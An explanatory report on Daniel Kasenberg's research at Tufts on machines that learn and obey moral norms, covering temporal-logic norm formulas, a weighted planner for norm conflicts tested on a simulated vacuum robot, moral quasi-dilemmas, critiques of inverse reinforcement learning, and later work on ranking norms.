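# Daniel Kasenberg and his research on machine norms at Tufts University

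## Who is Daniel Kasenberg, and why did he work on norms for machines?

Daniel Kasenberg is a computer scientist who worked on machines that follow norms as a graduate student at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He later joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. In his work, a norm is a moral or social rule that people expect an agent to follow, whether grave (do not kill) or minor (do not open an umbrella in a meeting). An agent is anything that acts, such as a robot, a program, or a person. His Tufts research belongs to machine ethics, a field that aims to give machines some capacity for moral reasoning. He wrote each norm as a formula in a logic for reasoning about time, so that a person could read it and a program could check it.

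### From Waterloo to Google DeepMind

According to his CV, Kasenberg studied at the University of Waterloo in Ontario from 2007 to 2014 and earned a Bachelor of Mathematics in applied mathematics and computer science. In 2014 he worked there as a research assistant in a human-computer interaction lab, using machine learning to extract procedures from online software tutorials. He moved to Tufts in 2015 for a joint PhD programme in computer science and cognitive science under Matthias Scheutz, and received a master's degree in computer science in 2018. The courses he highlights include moral psychology, ethics for AI and robotics, and information theory, which fairly reflect the mix of subjects in his papers.

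The same year, he was a research intern at DeepMind, where he worked on exploration in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through numerical rewards and punishments, and exploration is the problem of when the agent should try actions whose results it does not yet know. Exploration has no direct connection to norms, but many of the technical tools he used at Tufts came from reinforcement learning.

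Kasenberg's CV, written before he finished his PhD, gives the completion date as "2021 (expected)". Web searches turn up no record of his dissertation, so its title, date and chapters remain unknown, and this report relies on his published papers instead. His latest known blog post, *Moral Quasidilemmas and the Tuvix Problem* (January 2021), applies an idea from his research to an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*.

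By July 2024 he was at Google DeepMind, working on a quite different subject, AI for education. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) lists him among several dozen authors, with a mark that appears to denote a workstream lead. The team fine-tuned Gemini 1.0, a Google language model, into LearnLM-Tutor, a text-based tutor for one-to-one conversation, and built seven benchmarks of how well such a system teaches. Educators and learners preferred it on a number of pedagogical dimensions to a Gemini model given only a tailored prompt. These preferences are stronger evidence of what people like in a tutor than of how much they learn from one. Some of the principles the team drew from talks with educators, such as not giving away solutions too early, look much like norms, but the team worked on the model's teaching through fine-tuning data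 rather than formulas.

On his home page Kasenberg still appears as a PhD candidate, and no first-hand public source gives his present title.

### The lab at Tufts

Scheutz directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts. According to the lab's *Our Team* page, he has a doctorate in philosophy from Vienna and a joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana University. He told Tufts Now, in *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, that he became interested in robot ethics in the mid-2000s and first implemented normative reasoning in robots in 2014, the year before Kasenberg arrived.

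In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) had already asked what the human capacity for norms consists of and how engineers might build it into a robot. They proposed that people learn norms flexibly even though norms share a general logical format, that people store norms in structured form and keep updating them, and that context activates them. Kasenberg's formulas are one way to make that logical format exact.

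Scheutz also objects to the usual term, "value alignment", which researchers use for making a machine's behaviour consistent with human values. He prefers "norm alignment", because "machines really don't have any values" and because norms are more a social regulatory mechanism than an individual's assessment. If he held an open umbrella over his head during a meeting, he says, he would offend nobody's values but would still be doing something that people do not do.

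The first of these reasons seems weaker than the umbrella example, because people who talk about value alignment mostly have human values in mind, and a machine can serve those without holding any itself. As in the umbrella example, a machine could respect everything the people in the room care about and still behave in a way they find bizarre, because it broke an unwritten convention. Scheutz proposes starting from the law and broad principles (don't kill, don't steal, be polite), then letting the machine adapt them to the culture and pick up local norms.

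A machine that learns local norms can learn bad ones. In a 2017 blog post, Kasenberg gives the example of interracial marriage, which many people in the United States thought immoral decades ago. A machine that learned the local norms of that time would have learned that one too. Someone who prefers to talk about values can at least appeal to them when criticising a norm. Scheutz's larger principles might also provide grounds for criticism, but they would then be working much as values do.

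Kasenberg wrote most of his papers with a small group. Thomas Arnold worked with him and Scheutz on the more philosophical ones, beginning with *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), which criticises the idea that a machine could learn its ethics by inferring rewards from behaviour. Sarathy and Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines joined for *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), which deals with situations where every option the agent knows of breaks a moral requirement but an unknown option might break none. Sarathy had a law degree before he began his PhD under Scheutz and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Antonio Roque, Ravenna Thielstrom and Meia Chita-Tegmark co-wrote a paper on explanation, *Generating justifications for norm-related agent decisions*, and Roque and Thielstrom also co-wrote its companion, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*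 (2019).

The US National Science Foundation very probably funded some of this work. Its public repository holds copies of Arnold and colleagues' critique and of a 2018 follow-up, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, and papers normally reach that repository because the foundation supported the research. It is less clear which other bodies contributed.

The lab continued to work on norms after Kasenberg's papers. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz examine cases where reading a rule rigidly gets in the way of doing the right thing. Scheutz has also patented a safeguard that runs a copy of the robot's operating system through simulated tests and can override the robot's actions, or shut the robot down, if the copy fails. This safeguard checks a robot's behaviour from outside, whereas Kasenberg wanted norms to be part of how the agent decides what to do.

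### "Morally competent artificial agents"

On his CV and home page, Kasenberg said he aimed to develop "morally competent artificial agents". He meant agents that can learn people's moral and social norms, store them in a form they can reason with, and act on them. Such agents should also be able to cite the norms when someone asks why they did something. An agent can be competent in this sense if it handles norms well, even if it has no moral feelings and doesn't deserve praise or blame.

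Kasenberg gave his reasons in two short student papers from 2018. Robots were moving into settings where they would be around people and face complex decisions, and he wrote in *Inferring and Obeying Norms in Temporal Logic* that robots that ignored norms would be "at best unpopular, and at worst dangerous". In *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, he argued that programmers could not simply write the norms in, because people have perhaps too many of them, and because norms differ between cultures and change over time. An agent therefore has to learn them from instruction and from watching others. He added that norms may conflict, which makes them harder to learn and to obey, a problem that comes up in everything he published at Tufts.

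The table lists his other papers on these questions from 2017 to 2019.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Value Alignment or Misalignment* | AAAI Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society | Is inferring rewards from behaviour enough for ethical machines? |
| 2017 | *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* | IEEE Conference on Decision and Control | Can an agent infer readable rules from behaviour? |
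| 2018 | *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* | AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence | How should an agent act when it cannot satisfy all its norms? |
| 2018 | *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | Can an agent learn from behaviour how much each norm matters? |
| 2018 | *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | How does inferring norms compare with inferring rewards? |
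| 2018 | *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* | International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards | What if an apparent dilemma has a way out? |
| 2019 | *Generating justifications for norm-related agent decisions* | International Conference on Natural Language Generation | Can an agent justify its decisions in ordinary language? |
| 2019 | *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* | Workshop on natural language technology for explainable AI | Can a user question and change an agent's norms in conversation? |

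### Asimov's laws

Kasenberg's fullest explanation of his motives to a general audience is a July 2017 blog post, the first in his *AI Ethics* series. People who heard what he worked on kept telling him that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had already solved it. Asimov's three laws forbid a robot to injure a human or to allow harm through inaction; require it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and require it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Kasenberg objected to the idea that the laws settle anything, but not to Asimov, who (as Kasenberg understood it, not having read the books) spends many pages finding fault with them.

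He found three gaps in Asimov's laws of robotics. One is that ranking the laws settles conflicts between them but not conflicts within a single law. If one person orders a robot to keep a door closed and another orders it to open the door, the second law doesn't determine which order to follow. The trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one life to save five, creates the same kind of conflict within the first law.

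The first law is also hard to apply when harm is uncertain. People drive to work knowing that they might injure someone on the way, but a self-driving car that followed the law strictly would never carry passengers. If its designers loosened the law to rule out only actions the machine firmly believes will cause harm, the machine might join in a game of Russian roulette, since any single pull of the trigger will probably do nothing. The right reading lies between these two, and finding it requires reasoning about probabilities.

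The last gap is in the content of the rules, because somebody has to define "harm" and the definition changes over time. The interracial marriage example illustrates this, and he raises the same issue with euthanasia and abortion. Even if programmers started with a perfect definition, they would have to update it for as long as a society's values kept changing.

He then criticized hardwiring morality in general, though he rejected it less completely than the post's tone might suggest. He saw some value in writing down thousands or even millions of small rules, perhaps by crowdsourcing them and converting them automatically into code, but he thought it would be even better for robots to learn right and wrong from instruction and observation.

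The three gaps correspond closely to his later research, which covered a procedure for handling conflicts between norms, a probabilistic model for planning, and methods for learning norms. The research did less to address scale. His planner must be given its norms in advance, and in *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (2019) he conceded that its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, so it was far from handling thousands of little rules.

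### Should anyone build such machines?

In March 2018 Kasenberg published a post called "Moral Toasters and an Internet of Ethical Things". He explains on his home page that a new paper, which argued that developing morally competent artificial agents isn't justified, had set him thinking about ethical reasoning for various physical objects, "including the mighty toaster". He does not name the paper there, but the most likely candidate by far is *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins of Delft University of Technology. It came out less than six weeks before the post, criticises Scheutz by name, and contains a passage about kitchen appliances.

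That passage is meant to show that Scheutz's argument leads to an absurd conclusion. Scheutz had written that any ordinary situation can become morally charged, because whatever a robot does or fails to do may harm someone, and that building morally competent robots is the only way to minimise such harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that harm now includes the theft and misuse of personal data, so on Scheutz's view every connected device in a home would need moral reasoning, including the television, phone, fridge, alarm clock and kettle, a conclusion they call untenable.

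Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. They also cite Corti, an AI system that monitors emergency calls and flags signs of a possible heart attack, while the human operator still decides what to do. Engineers already prevent harm by putting guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, and by keeping dangerous tools out of the wrong places. If safety is the goal, van Wynsberghe and Robbins want people to say "safe robots" and drop the word "moral", which invites users to believe that the machine cares about them. They also call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

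The reductio works against Scheutz's claim as they quote it, but it does less damage to the research. A toaster has one job, and its designer can list most of the ways it might hurt someone, so a guard is enough. Scheutz's example in the Tufts Now interview is a hospital robot that goes to fetch something from a supply closet, finds the door locked, and has to find a key and make a new plan. A guard fitted at the factory can't settle whether the robot may take a key from a nurse's desk or interrupt a doctor to ask. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would reply that hospitals should restrict what the robot does, or leave such decisions to a person, and for many uses they are surely right. The disagreement is then about how far people will send robots into open-ended settings where nobody is available to decide each case.

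One of their own examples also weakens their argument. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. They use the case to show how hard it is to know what a machine should do. But the breathalyser is a plain safety feature of the kind they recommend elsewhere, and it fails here because it cannot weigh the drunk-driving rule against a threat to someone's life. Kasenberg was working on this kind of problem, called a norm conflict. A machine that could weigh the two might not do it well, and a car that made exceptions would sometimes make them for the wrong driver.

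In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan weighed the arguments on both sides and concluded that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. They start from a view close to Scheutz's, that it seems inevitable that people will have to equip machines with moral skills as they enter rich social settings. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that this is inevitable.

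### A model of chance and a logic of time

Kasenberg's technical work builds on two existing tools: Markov decision processes, which model chance, and linear temporal logic, which expresses rules. In the abstract of a March 2019 talk at Brown University, *Toward Agents that Can Learn and Obey Moral Norms*, he described agents that act in these processes and have goals written in this logic.

A Markov decision process (MDP) divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and planning is the search for a good policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Kasenberg explains in the second *AI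 Ethics* post (2017), the agent also receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to maximise the total over time, with later rewards counting for less.

In the same post, he gives the example of paying rent. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that a tenant's state consists of the day of the month and a bank balance, that the actions are "pay" and "wait", and that one bank transfer in twenty fails at random. A tenant who waits until the last day pays on time with probability 0.95. One who starts on the third-last day and tries again after each failure has three attempts. All three fail with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125, so this tenant pays on time about 99.99% of the time. No policy can guarantee payment on time, so it makes sense to ask such an agent only for a high probability of keeping the norm. This begins to address the problem of the car that never leaves the garage, though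 the model doesn't specify how high the probability should be.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about how things unfold over time. It starts from simple propositions that are true or false at each step and combines them with words like "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). To these it adds operators for time: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step", and U for "until". A first attempt at the rent norm might be:

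G(due → F paid)

At every step, if rent falls due, then the tenant eventually pays. This is too weak. A tenant who pays ten years late satisfies it, and at no point along the way can the landlord say that the tenant has broken it. A deadline repairs it:

G(due → (¬end U paid))

Here "end" is true at the step when the month closes. The formula means that whenever rent falls due, the month must not end until the tenant has paid. It holds for a run of four steps in which rent falls due, nothing happens, the tenant pays, and the month ends. If the month instead ends at the third step and the tenant pays at the fourth, the formula fails at the third step because "end" becomes true before "paid" does. The late payment does not change this.

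The formula depends on whether the tenant has already paid this month's rent, but the tenant's state includes only the day and the balance, which aren't enough to determine that. Kasenberg's papers handle this by converting each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events as they happen and tracks whether they satisfy the formula so far.

LTL appealed to him because people can read it. A landlord could check the rent formula after a few minutes' instruction, but not a long table of rewards. The logic does not specify what the propositions mean, however. The first half of Asimov's first law can be written as G ¬harm, but someone still has to tell the machine what counts as harm.

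In the planning work, Kasenberg pairs each formula with a weight for the norm's importance. He needs the weights because norms can conflict. For example, a tenant with two bills and enough money for only one will break a rule whatever they do.

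## What should a machine do when its norms conflict?

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed a way for a machine to plan when it can't keep all its norms and chance affects what happens.

Kasenberg and Scheutz began with a fault in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Suppose a tenant ought to pay the rent and ought to pay for electricity, but can't afford both. By the rules of this logic, the tenant ought to pay both. In classical logic an impossible statement implies every other statement, and in standard deontic logic whatever an obligation implies is also obligatory, so the tenant also ought to set fire to the building. Logicians call this normative explosion. They can block it by weakening one of the logic's basic principles, such as "ought implies can", but those principles otherwise seem self-evident. Kasenberg and Scheutz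 instead stopped deriving obligations from one another and asked how well an agent can satisfy its norms in a particular environment.

Conflicting norms cause a separate problem in planning. Earlier work in robotics had shown how to find the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula in an MDP, and a programmer could join all the norms into one formula and give it to such a planner. But when the norms conflict, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, so all policies tie for best. This can happen even with a single norm. If a robot must keep the floor clean at all times, and someone in the house keeps making messes, the robot is certain to fail eventually, so the planner ranks cleaning all day no higher than never leaving the dock.

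### Suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩ of a positive weight and a formula, and software converts the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. For the rent norm, G(due → (¬end U paid)), three states are enough: nothing owed, rent owed, and broken. The event "due" moves the automaton from "nothing owed" to "rent owed", and "paid" moves it back. If "end" arrives while the tenant still owes rent, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. A Rabin automaton accepts or rejects an endless run of events based on which states the run visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. This one accepts runs that visit "nothing owed" infinitely often and rejects those that reach "broken" or stay at "rent owed" forever.

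Because "broken" is permanent, a tenant who has missed one deadline gains nothing by paying late. Kasenberg and Scheutz fix this by giving the agent an extra choice. At every step, the agent picks an ordinary action and decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. If the agent keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual, and there is no penalty. If the agent suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs a penalty of w.

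A tenant with no money on the last day of the month can suspend the rent norm for that one step. The automaton never reads "end", so it stays at "rent owed", and a payment the next day still settles the debt. If another month ends without payment, the tenant must suspend the norm again. The method can therefore distinguish a payment one day late from one ten years late, which the formula alone cannot do.

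The violation cost of a run adds up these charges, with later ones counting for less:

Viol = Σ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

In the experiments, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the penalty for suspending a norm shrinks by about 1% for each step that the suspension lies in the future. Without discounting, suspending any norm forever would carry an infinite penalty, and the planner couldn't compare two policies that both did so. With discounting, the penalty for permanently suspending a norm of weight w is w/(1 − 0.99), or 100 times the weight.

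The planner combines the model of the world with all the automata, so each combined state records both the situation and the status of every norm. It searches for regions where the agent can remain forever with every automaton still accepting. It then uses value iteration to find the behaviour with the lowest penalty inside those regions and the way to reach them with the lowest penalty. Value iteration is a standard procedure that repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's future penalty until the estimates settle. The planner then produces a set of permitted actions for each state. If several actions tie for the lowest penalty, a separate program can choose among them to pursue the robot's ordinary goals.

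The behaviour with the lowest penalty inside a region might put off forever something that a norm requires repeatedly. An agent can avoid this by occasionally acting at random, but Kasenberg and Scheutz got better results by running the search for regions a second time with only the lowest-penalty actions, which removed the problem in every domain they tried. Actions can also fail by chance, as when a tenant decides to keep the rent norm but the bank transfer fails. After each step, the agent therefore goes back over its history and reassigns which norms it counts as kept or suspended, so that the total penalty, past and future, is as low as possible.

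### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four norms. It should keep all rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (weight 200), not injure humans or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000), and not talk to people who are already talking (weight 5). The robot shares two rooms with one human, who moves between them with probability 0.125 at each step and usually leaves new messes. The robot can recharge its battery at a dock, but it cannot recover lost "health".

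When cleaning is its only norm, the robot vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks. It has to suspend the norm for a few steps while it recharges, but if its battery went flat, it would have to suspend the norm forever. The other three scenarios each add a norm and a hazard.

| Scenario | Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait three steps for it to evaporate | 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 |
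| Puddle | Vacuum it and suffer damage | 200 |
| Broken glass | Vacuum it and suffer damage | 200 |
| Broken glass | Ignore it for one step | at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| Broken glass, human on the phone | Warn the human and leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
| Broken glass, human on the phone | Vacuum it and suffer damage | 200 |

The robot waits for the puddle to dry, and if the human makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, it cleans that up. It vacuums the broken glass at once, because the human has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step. In the phone scenario, the robot can also warn the human, who can then step around the glass safely. Reaching the human takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that the call is still going on by then, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 3.96. The robot also incurs a penalty of 100 for leaving the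 glass on the floor forever. Waiting for the call to end would avoid at most the 3.96 and would risk an injury weighted at 40,000.

These choices are sensible and the robot's reasons for them are easy to follow, but the last one depends heavily on the weights. If the robot's own safety had a weight of 50 instead of 200, the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself rather than disturb the caller. The paper doesn't include this variant, but by the same arithmetic any weight below about 104 would have this effect. The logic gives no reason to prefer 200 to 50, so Kasenberg and Scheutz made the moral judgement about how much damage to a machine a clean floor is worth when they chose the weight.

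Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced discounting to keep the sums finite, but the choice of discount factor is also partly a moral judgement. At 0.99, the total penalty for violating a norm can never exceed 100 times the norm's weight. A floor that stays dirty forever has a penalty of 100, which can't outweigh one immediate step of damage to the robot. Permanent damage to the robot has a penalty of 20,000, which can't outweigh one certain and immediate injury to a human. So these three weights work almost like a strict ranking, whether or not Kasenberg and Scheutz chose them for that reason. If the discount factor were 0.995, the penalty for the dirty floor alone would be 200, the total for warning would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead of interrupting someone to warn them.

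Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They considered two alternatives. Planning over a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted, and if the machine minimised the average penalty per step over an endless run, a temporary violation wouldn't matter. They suggest a hybrid might work.

They also concede that running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. For every ordinary action, four norms give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend, and twenty give 1,048,576. The norms' automata also multiply the number of states. If every automaton had three states, like the one for rent, eight norms could make the model up to 6,561 times larger. Choosing in advance which norms are likely to be relevant might help, but they left that for later.

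The planner also needs the probability of every outcome of every action and a full view of the state of the world, and a household robot has neither. The evaluation is a proof of concept in four small scenarios, and Kasenberg and Scheutz didn't compare the robot's choices with what people would want it to do.

### When a dilemma may have a way out

The robot has the same options in both broken-glass scenarios, except that in the phone scenario it can also give a warning, because its programmers put that on its list of actions. A person might have thought of giving a warning unprompted, or might have put a chair over the glass.

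*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* starts from this weakness. Kasenberg and colleagues observe that designers of moral machines tend either to assume that a dilemma is genuine or to use simulated worlds small enough to determine whether it is, as in the vacuum robot paper. They define a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which the agent knows of several courses of action, possibly including doing nothing, that each violate some of its moral requirements, and isn't immediately aware of any course that satisfies them all. They add that the known options must violate different sets of requirements, to keep the ordinary sense of "dilemma".

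In their main example, someone stands in the cockpit of a train heading towards five railway workers. The brakes have failed. A switch would send the train onto another track, where it would kill one person, and the junction is about ten seconds away. Unlike in the standard trolley problem, the cockpit is full of buttons and levers, and one of them might stop the train. The person can learn whether a solution exists only by finding one or by trying everything.

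An agent may miss a solution because there are too many possible plans to check, or because it lacks some fact about the world, such as where the emergency brake is. In the first case, it can search mostly by thinking, which does no harm apart from using up time. Kasenberg and colleagues say it should probably keep searching for as long as it can, while leaving enough time to carry out the least bad option it has found. Looking for missing facts is more dangerous, because the agent may have to pull levers to find out what they do, and a lever might make things worse or rule out the real solution. They accept that in some of these cases the agent should treat the situation as a genuine dilemma. Even then, shouting and waving at the workers is so unlikely to hurt anyone that it may be obligatory.

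They raise an objection to their own proposal. To search well, a machine must identify which of countless possible plans might matter morally. This looks like an instance of the frame problem, the hard problem of working out what is relevant to a situation, so quasi-dilemmas may set too high a standard for machines. They reply that nobody should expect a machine to solve every solvable case in time, but that designers should still build machines that try to, as effectively as current methods allow.

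This seems right as advice to designers, but it is less helpful for evaluation, their other intended use for quasi-dilemmas. If a machine can fail to find the way out and still have done well, an evaluator needs some measure of a good search. The paper provides neither such a measure nor an algorithm. For a formal treatment, it refers readers to the "MacGyver problem" of Sarathy and Scheutz, in which an agent has to go beyond its initial model of what actions are possible.

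Kasenberg returned to time pressure in his 2019 post *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics*. Chidi, a character in the television comedy *The Good Place*, is an ethicist who analyzes each decision so exhaustively that he does little good and exasperates everyone. Kasenberg thought much of machine ethics, including his own planner, had the same defect. The planner ran quickly with three or four norms but could take hours with seven or eight. He gave the example of a driver who turns a corner and sees a pedestrian in the road. The driver should obviously swerve, but a car that first examined the moral consequences of every option would hit the pedestrian before it decided.

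The criticism is slightly unfair, because the planner does its heavy computation once, before the robot moves. Those hours would not be a problem in a fixed and fully known world, but they matter on a real robot because it would have to plan again whenever it encountered something its model left out.

His remedy came from research on how people decide with limited time, information and brainpower, known as bounded rationality. People substitute an easier question for the hard one, consider only the options that come to mind, and stop at the first acceptable one. This last habit is consistent with the advice to search a quasi-dilemma for as long as possible. None of the known options in a quasi-dilemma is acceptable, so even someone who settles for "good enough" has a reason to keep looking until time runs short. Kasenberg admitted that he had not yet used any of these ideas in his technical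 work.

In *Moral Quasidilemmas and the Tuvix Problem*, the January 2021 post, Kasenberg discusses a case with no deadline. In an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, a transporter accident fuses two crew members, Tuvok and Neelix, into a new person called Tuvix. When the crew discover how to reverse the process, Captain Janeway orders it over Tuvix's protests, which ends his life and restores the other two. Kasenberg leans slightly towards thinking this was wrong, but he cares more that nobody on the senior staff proposed looking for a way to keep all three alive, although a transporter had once duplicated an officer on another ship and nothing forced them to act quickly. He doesn't say how long they should have looked. With no deadline, a duty to keep searching could delay the decision indefinitely while Tuvok and Neelix remained lost.

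### Ranking norms instead of weighing them

Kasenberg and Scheutz settled by hand which norms give way to which, and more recent researchers have mostly worked on how to decide this. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan asked the designer only to rank the norms, and computed the weights from the ranking. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues several goals at once. A restraining bolt is a *Star Wars* device that makes droids obey.) They write each norm as a formula describing its violation and attach a punishment to that violation. An algorithm then finds the smallest punishments that make the agent's best policy follow the ranking, so that a lower norm never prevails over a higher one.

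They tested this on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell. The merchant's top norm is to reach the market before sunset and the next is to avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market runs through one. With only the danger norm, the merchant circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, it crosses the dangerous area it can't avoid but stays out of a second one, even though a route through the second offers more to collect.

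The computed punishments were 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm got the smaller punishment, presumably because the merchant already earns rewards at the market and needs less incentive to go there. Kasenberg and Scheutz use weights to express how much a norm matters, but these weights are chosen to produce the right behaviour in a particular environment. Someone who read them as moral priorities would rank the two norms in the wrong order.

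Neufeld and colleagues credit the 2018 planner with handling conflicts, but note that the 2018 work doesn't discuss permissions or contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once an agent has broken a norm. Their merchant, for instance, must hand over its goods if bandits attack it in a dangerous area. The merchant also learns by trial and error instead of starting with a full model of the world, though the step that computes the punishments uses a form of value iteration, which ordinarily needs such a model. That step took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for two norms, so the computation required remains a serious obstacle.

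A strict ranking with collision avoidance at the top also recreates the problem of the self-driving car that never leaves the garage. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, raise this objection to the earlier method and loosen the ranking, so that a large gain on a lesser norm can justify a slight loss on a greater one. They no longer derive the punishments. They train agents with many different combinations of punishments and score the results with a formula in which moving up one rank multiplies a norm's importance by ten.

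In a version of Pac-Man, they required the player to eat a ghost early on and, as a less important norm, never to eat ghosts. Their better learning algorithm broke the more important norm in fewer than 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, close to the minimum that norm allows. Like Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, the loosened ranking again permits trade-offs, and someone still has to choose the number ten.

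The agent in Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) settles conflicts without weights. It delivers packages across a narrow bridge and has rules that link facts to duties. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. When the agent can't fulfil both duties, it follows a priority order over the reasons, which it learns from a "moral judge" that corrects it case by case. In Dargasz's experiments the judge was a program, but in principle it could be a group of people affected by the system.

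This is probably closer to how people teach norms, and a correction like "you should have saved her first" is easier to give than a number. But a ranking of reasons leaves out probabilities. Dargasz suggests that an agent that ranks rescue higher could arguably justify pushing one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Most people would first want to know how likely each of the two was to die. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner can at least take that into account, as when it multiplies the weight of an injury by the chance that the human walks in.

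Other designers make some norms unbreakable. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) ran five kinds of simulated rescue vehicle through 1,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the user had told the vehicle to save one particular victim. Their "dutiful" vehicle never plans a rescue inside a hazard zone, and it stops for another victim only if it can still reach the assigned one in time. It completed 81% of its assigned rescues, against 51% for a similar vehicle without that last check, and saved more people overall. But in the runs where crossing a hazard took no extra time, a vehicle with no norms drove straight through and saved the assigned victim every time. The dutiful vehicle had no way to suspend the hazard rule for a few steps to reach a victim.

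## Can a machine learn norms by watching behaviour?

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the vacuum robot its norms and weights by hand, but Kasenberg wanted machines to learn norms partly by watching people. When he began publishing on the question in 2017, a prominent proposal for aligning machines with human values was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), suggested by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and others.

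In his August 2017 blog post, Kasenberg compares reinforcement learning to training his parents-in-law's puppy with rewards and punishments. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the process. The program watches someone behave and works out a reward function that would make that behaviour worthwhile, then can pursue the same rewards. Unlike plain copying, this lets the program act sensibly in situations it never saw and reach the same goals with a different body, such as one with wheels instead of legs.

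### The case against learning ethics as rewards

Arnold and colleagues agreed that machines should learn from behaviour, but they doubted that a reward function could hold everything an ethical machine needs to learn. One of their objections was that a reward function assigns numbers to states and actions, so anyone who suspects that a robot has learned something bad must make sense of those numbers before they can correct the robot. If a robot is standing in a queue, for example, someone might ask how it learned to do that, what it is waiting for, or what the rule is. These questions need different answers, and a high score for standing there doesn't provide any of them.

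A norm can also be hard to infer from behaviour, because people can follow the same norm in different ways. If someone is in pain, one person might call a nurse while another rushes over to hold their hand.

Kasenberg adds in his blog post that learned rewards are hard to transfer to new settings because they are tied to the states of the environment where the machine observed behaviour. A robot that has learned the value of various kitchen states can't easily use those values in a hospital, where the states represent different facts, even if the same moral principles apply in both.

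The most technical objection is about the order of events. In standard IRL, the reward for a step depends only on the state before it, the action, and the state after it. For any such reward function, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state earns as much reward as any other policy can. So if the right action depends on how the machine reached its present state, no such reward function can make the right behaviour earn more than every policy that ignores that history.

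Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three states, A, B and C, laid out like three rooms in a row. Their two norms amount to a ban on turning back in B. A machine that entered B from A must go on to C, and one that entered from C must go on to A. But B is the same state in both cases, so a machine that chooses its move from its present state alone can't reliably obey the norms. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of any fixed choice at 50%, but the rate is higher. A machine that always leaves B for C gets it right the first time and then turns back on every later visit, because from then on it always arrives from C. A machine that tossed a coin in B would fail only half the time.

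Supporters of IRL could reply that the missing fact can simply be added to the state. A robot tenant's state could include whether it has paid this month's rent. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a machine that hasn't yet learned the norm can't know which facts to add, and neither can its designers. Knowing in advance exactly what will matter is almost the same as knowing the norm. The designers could add the machine's whole history, but then the machine would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had seen.

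Kasenberg and his colleagues accept that inverse reinforcement learning could overcome the problem if the machine could add the relevant facts as it learned. They point out that their own approach, norm inference, already does this. It looks for an explicit formula that explains the behaviour, and each formula comes with an automaton that keeps track of whatever the formula requires. A recurrent neural network might do the same, though people would find its memory hard to read.

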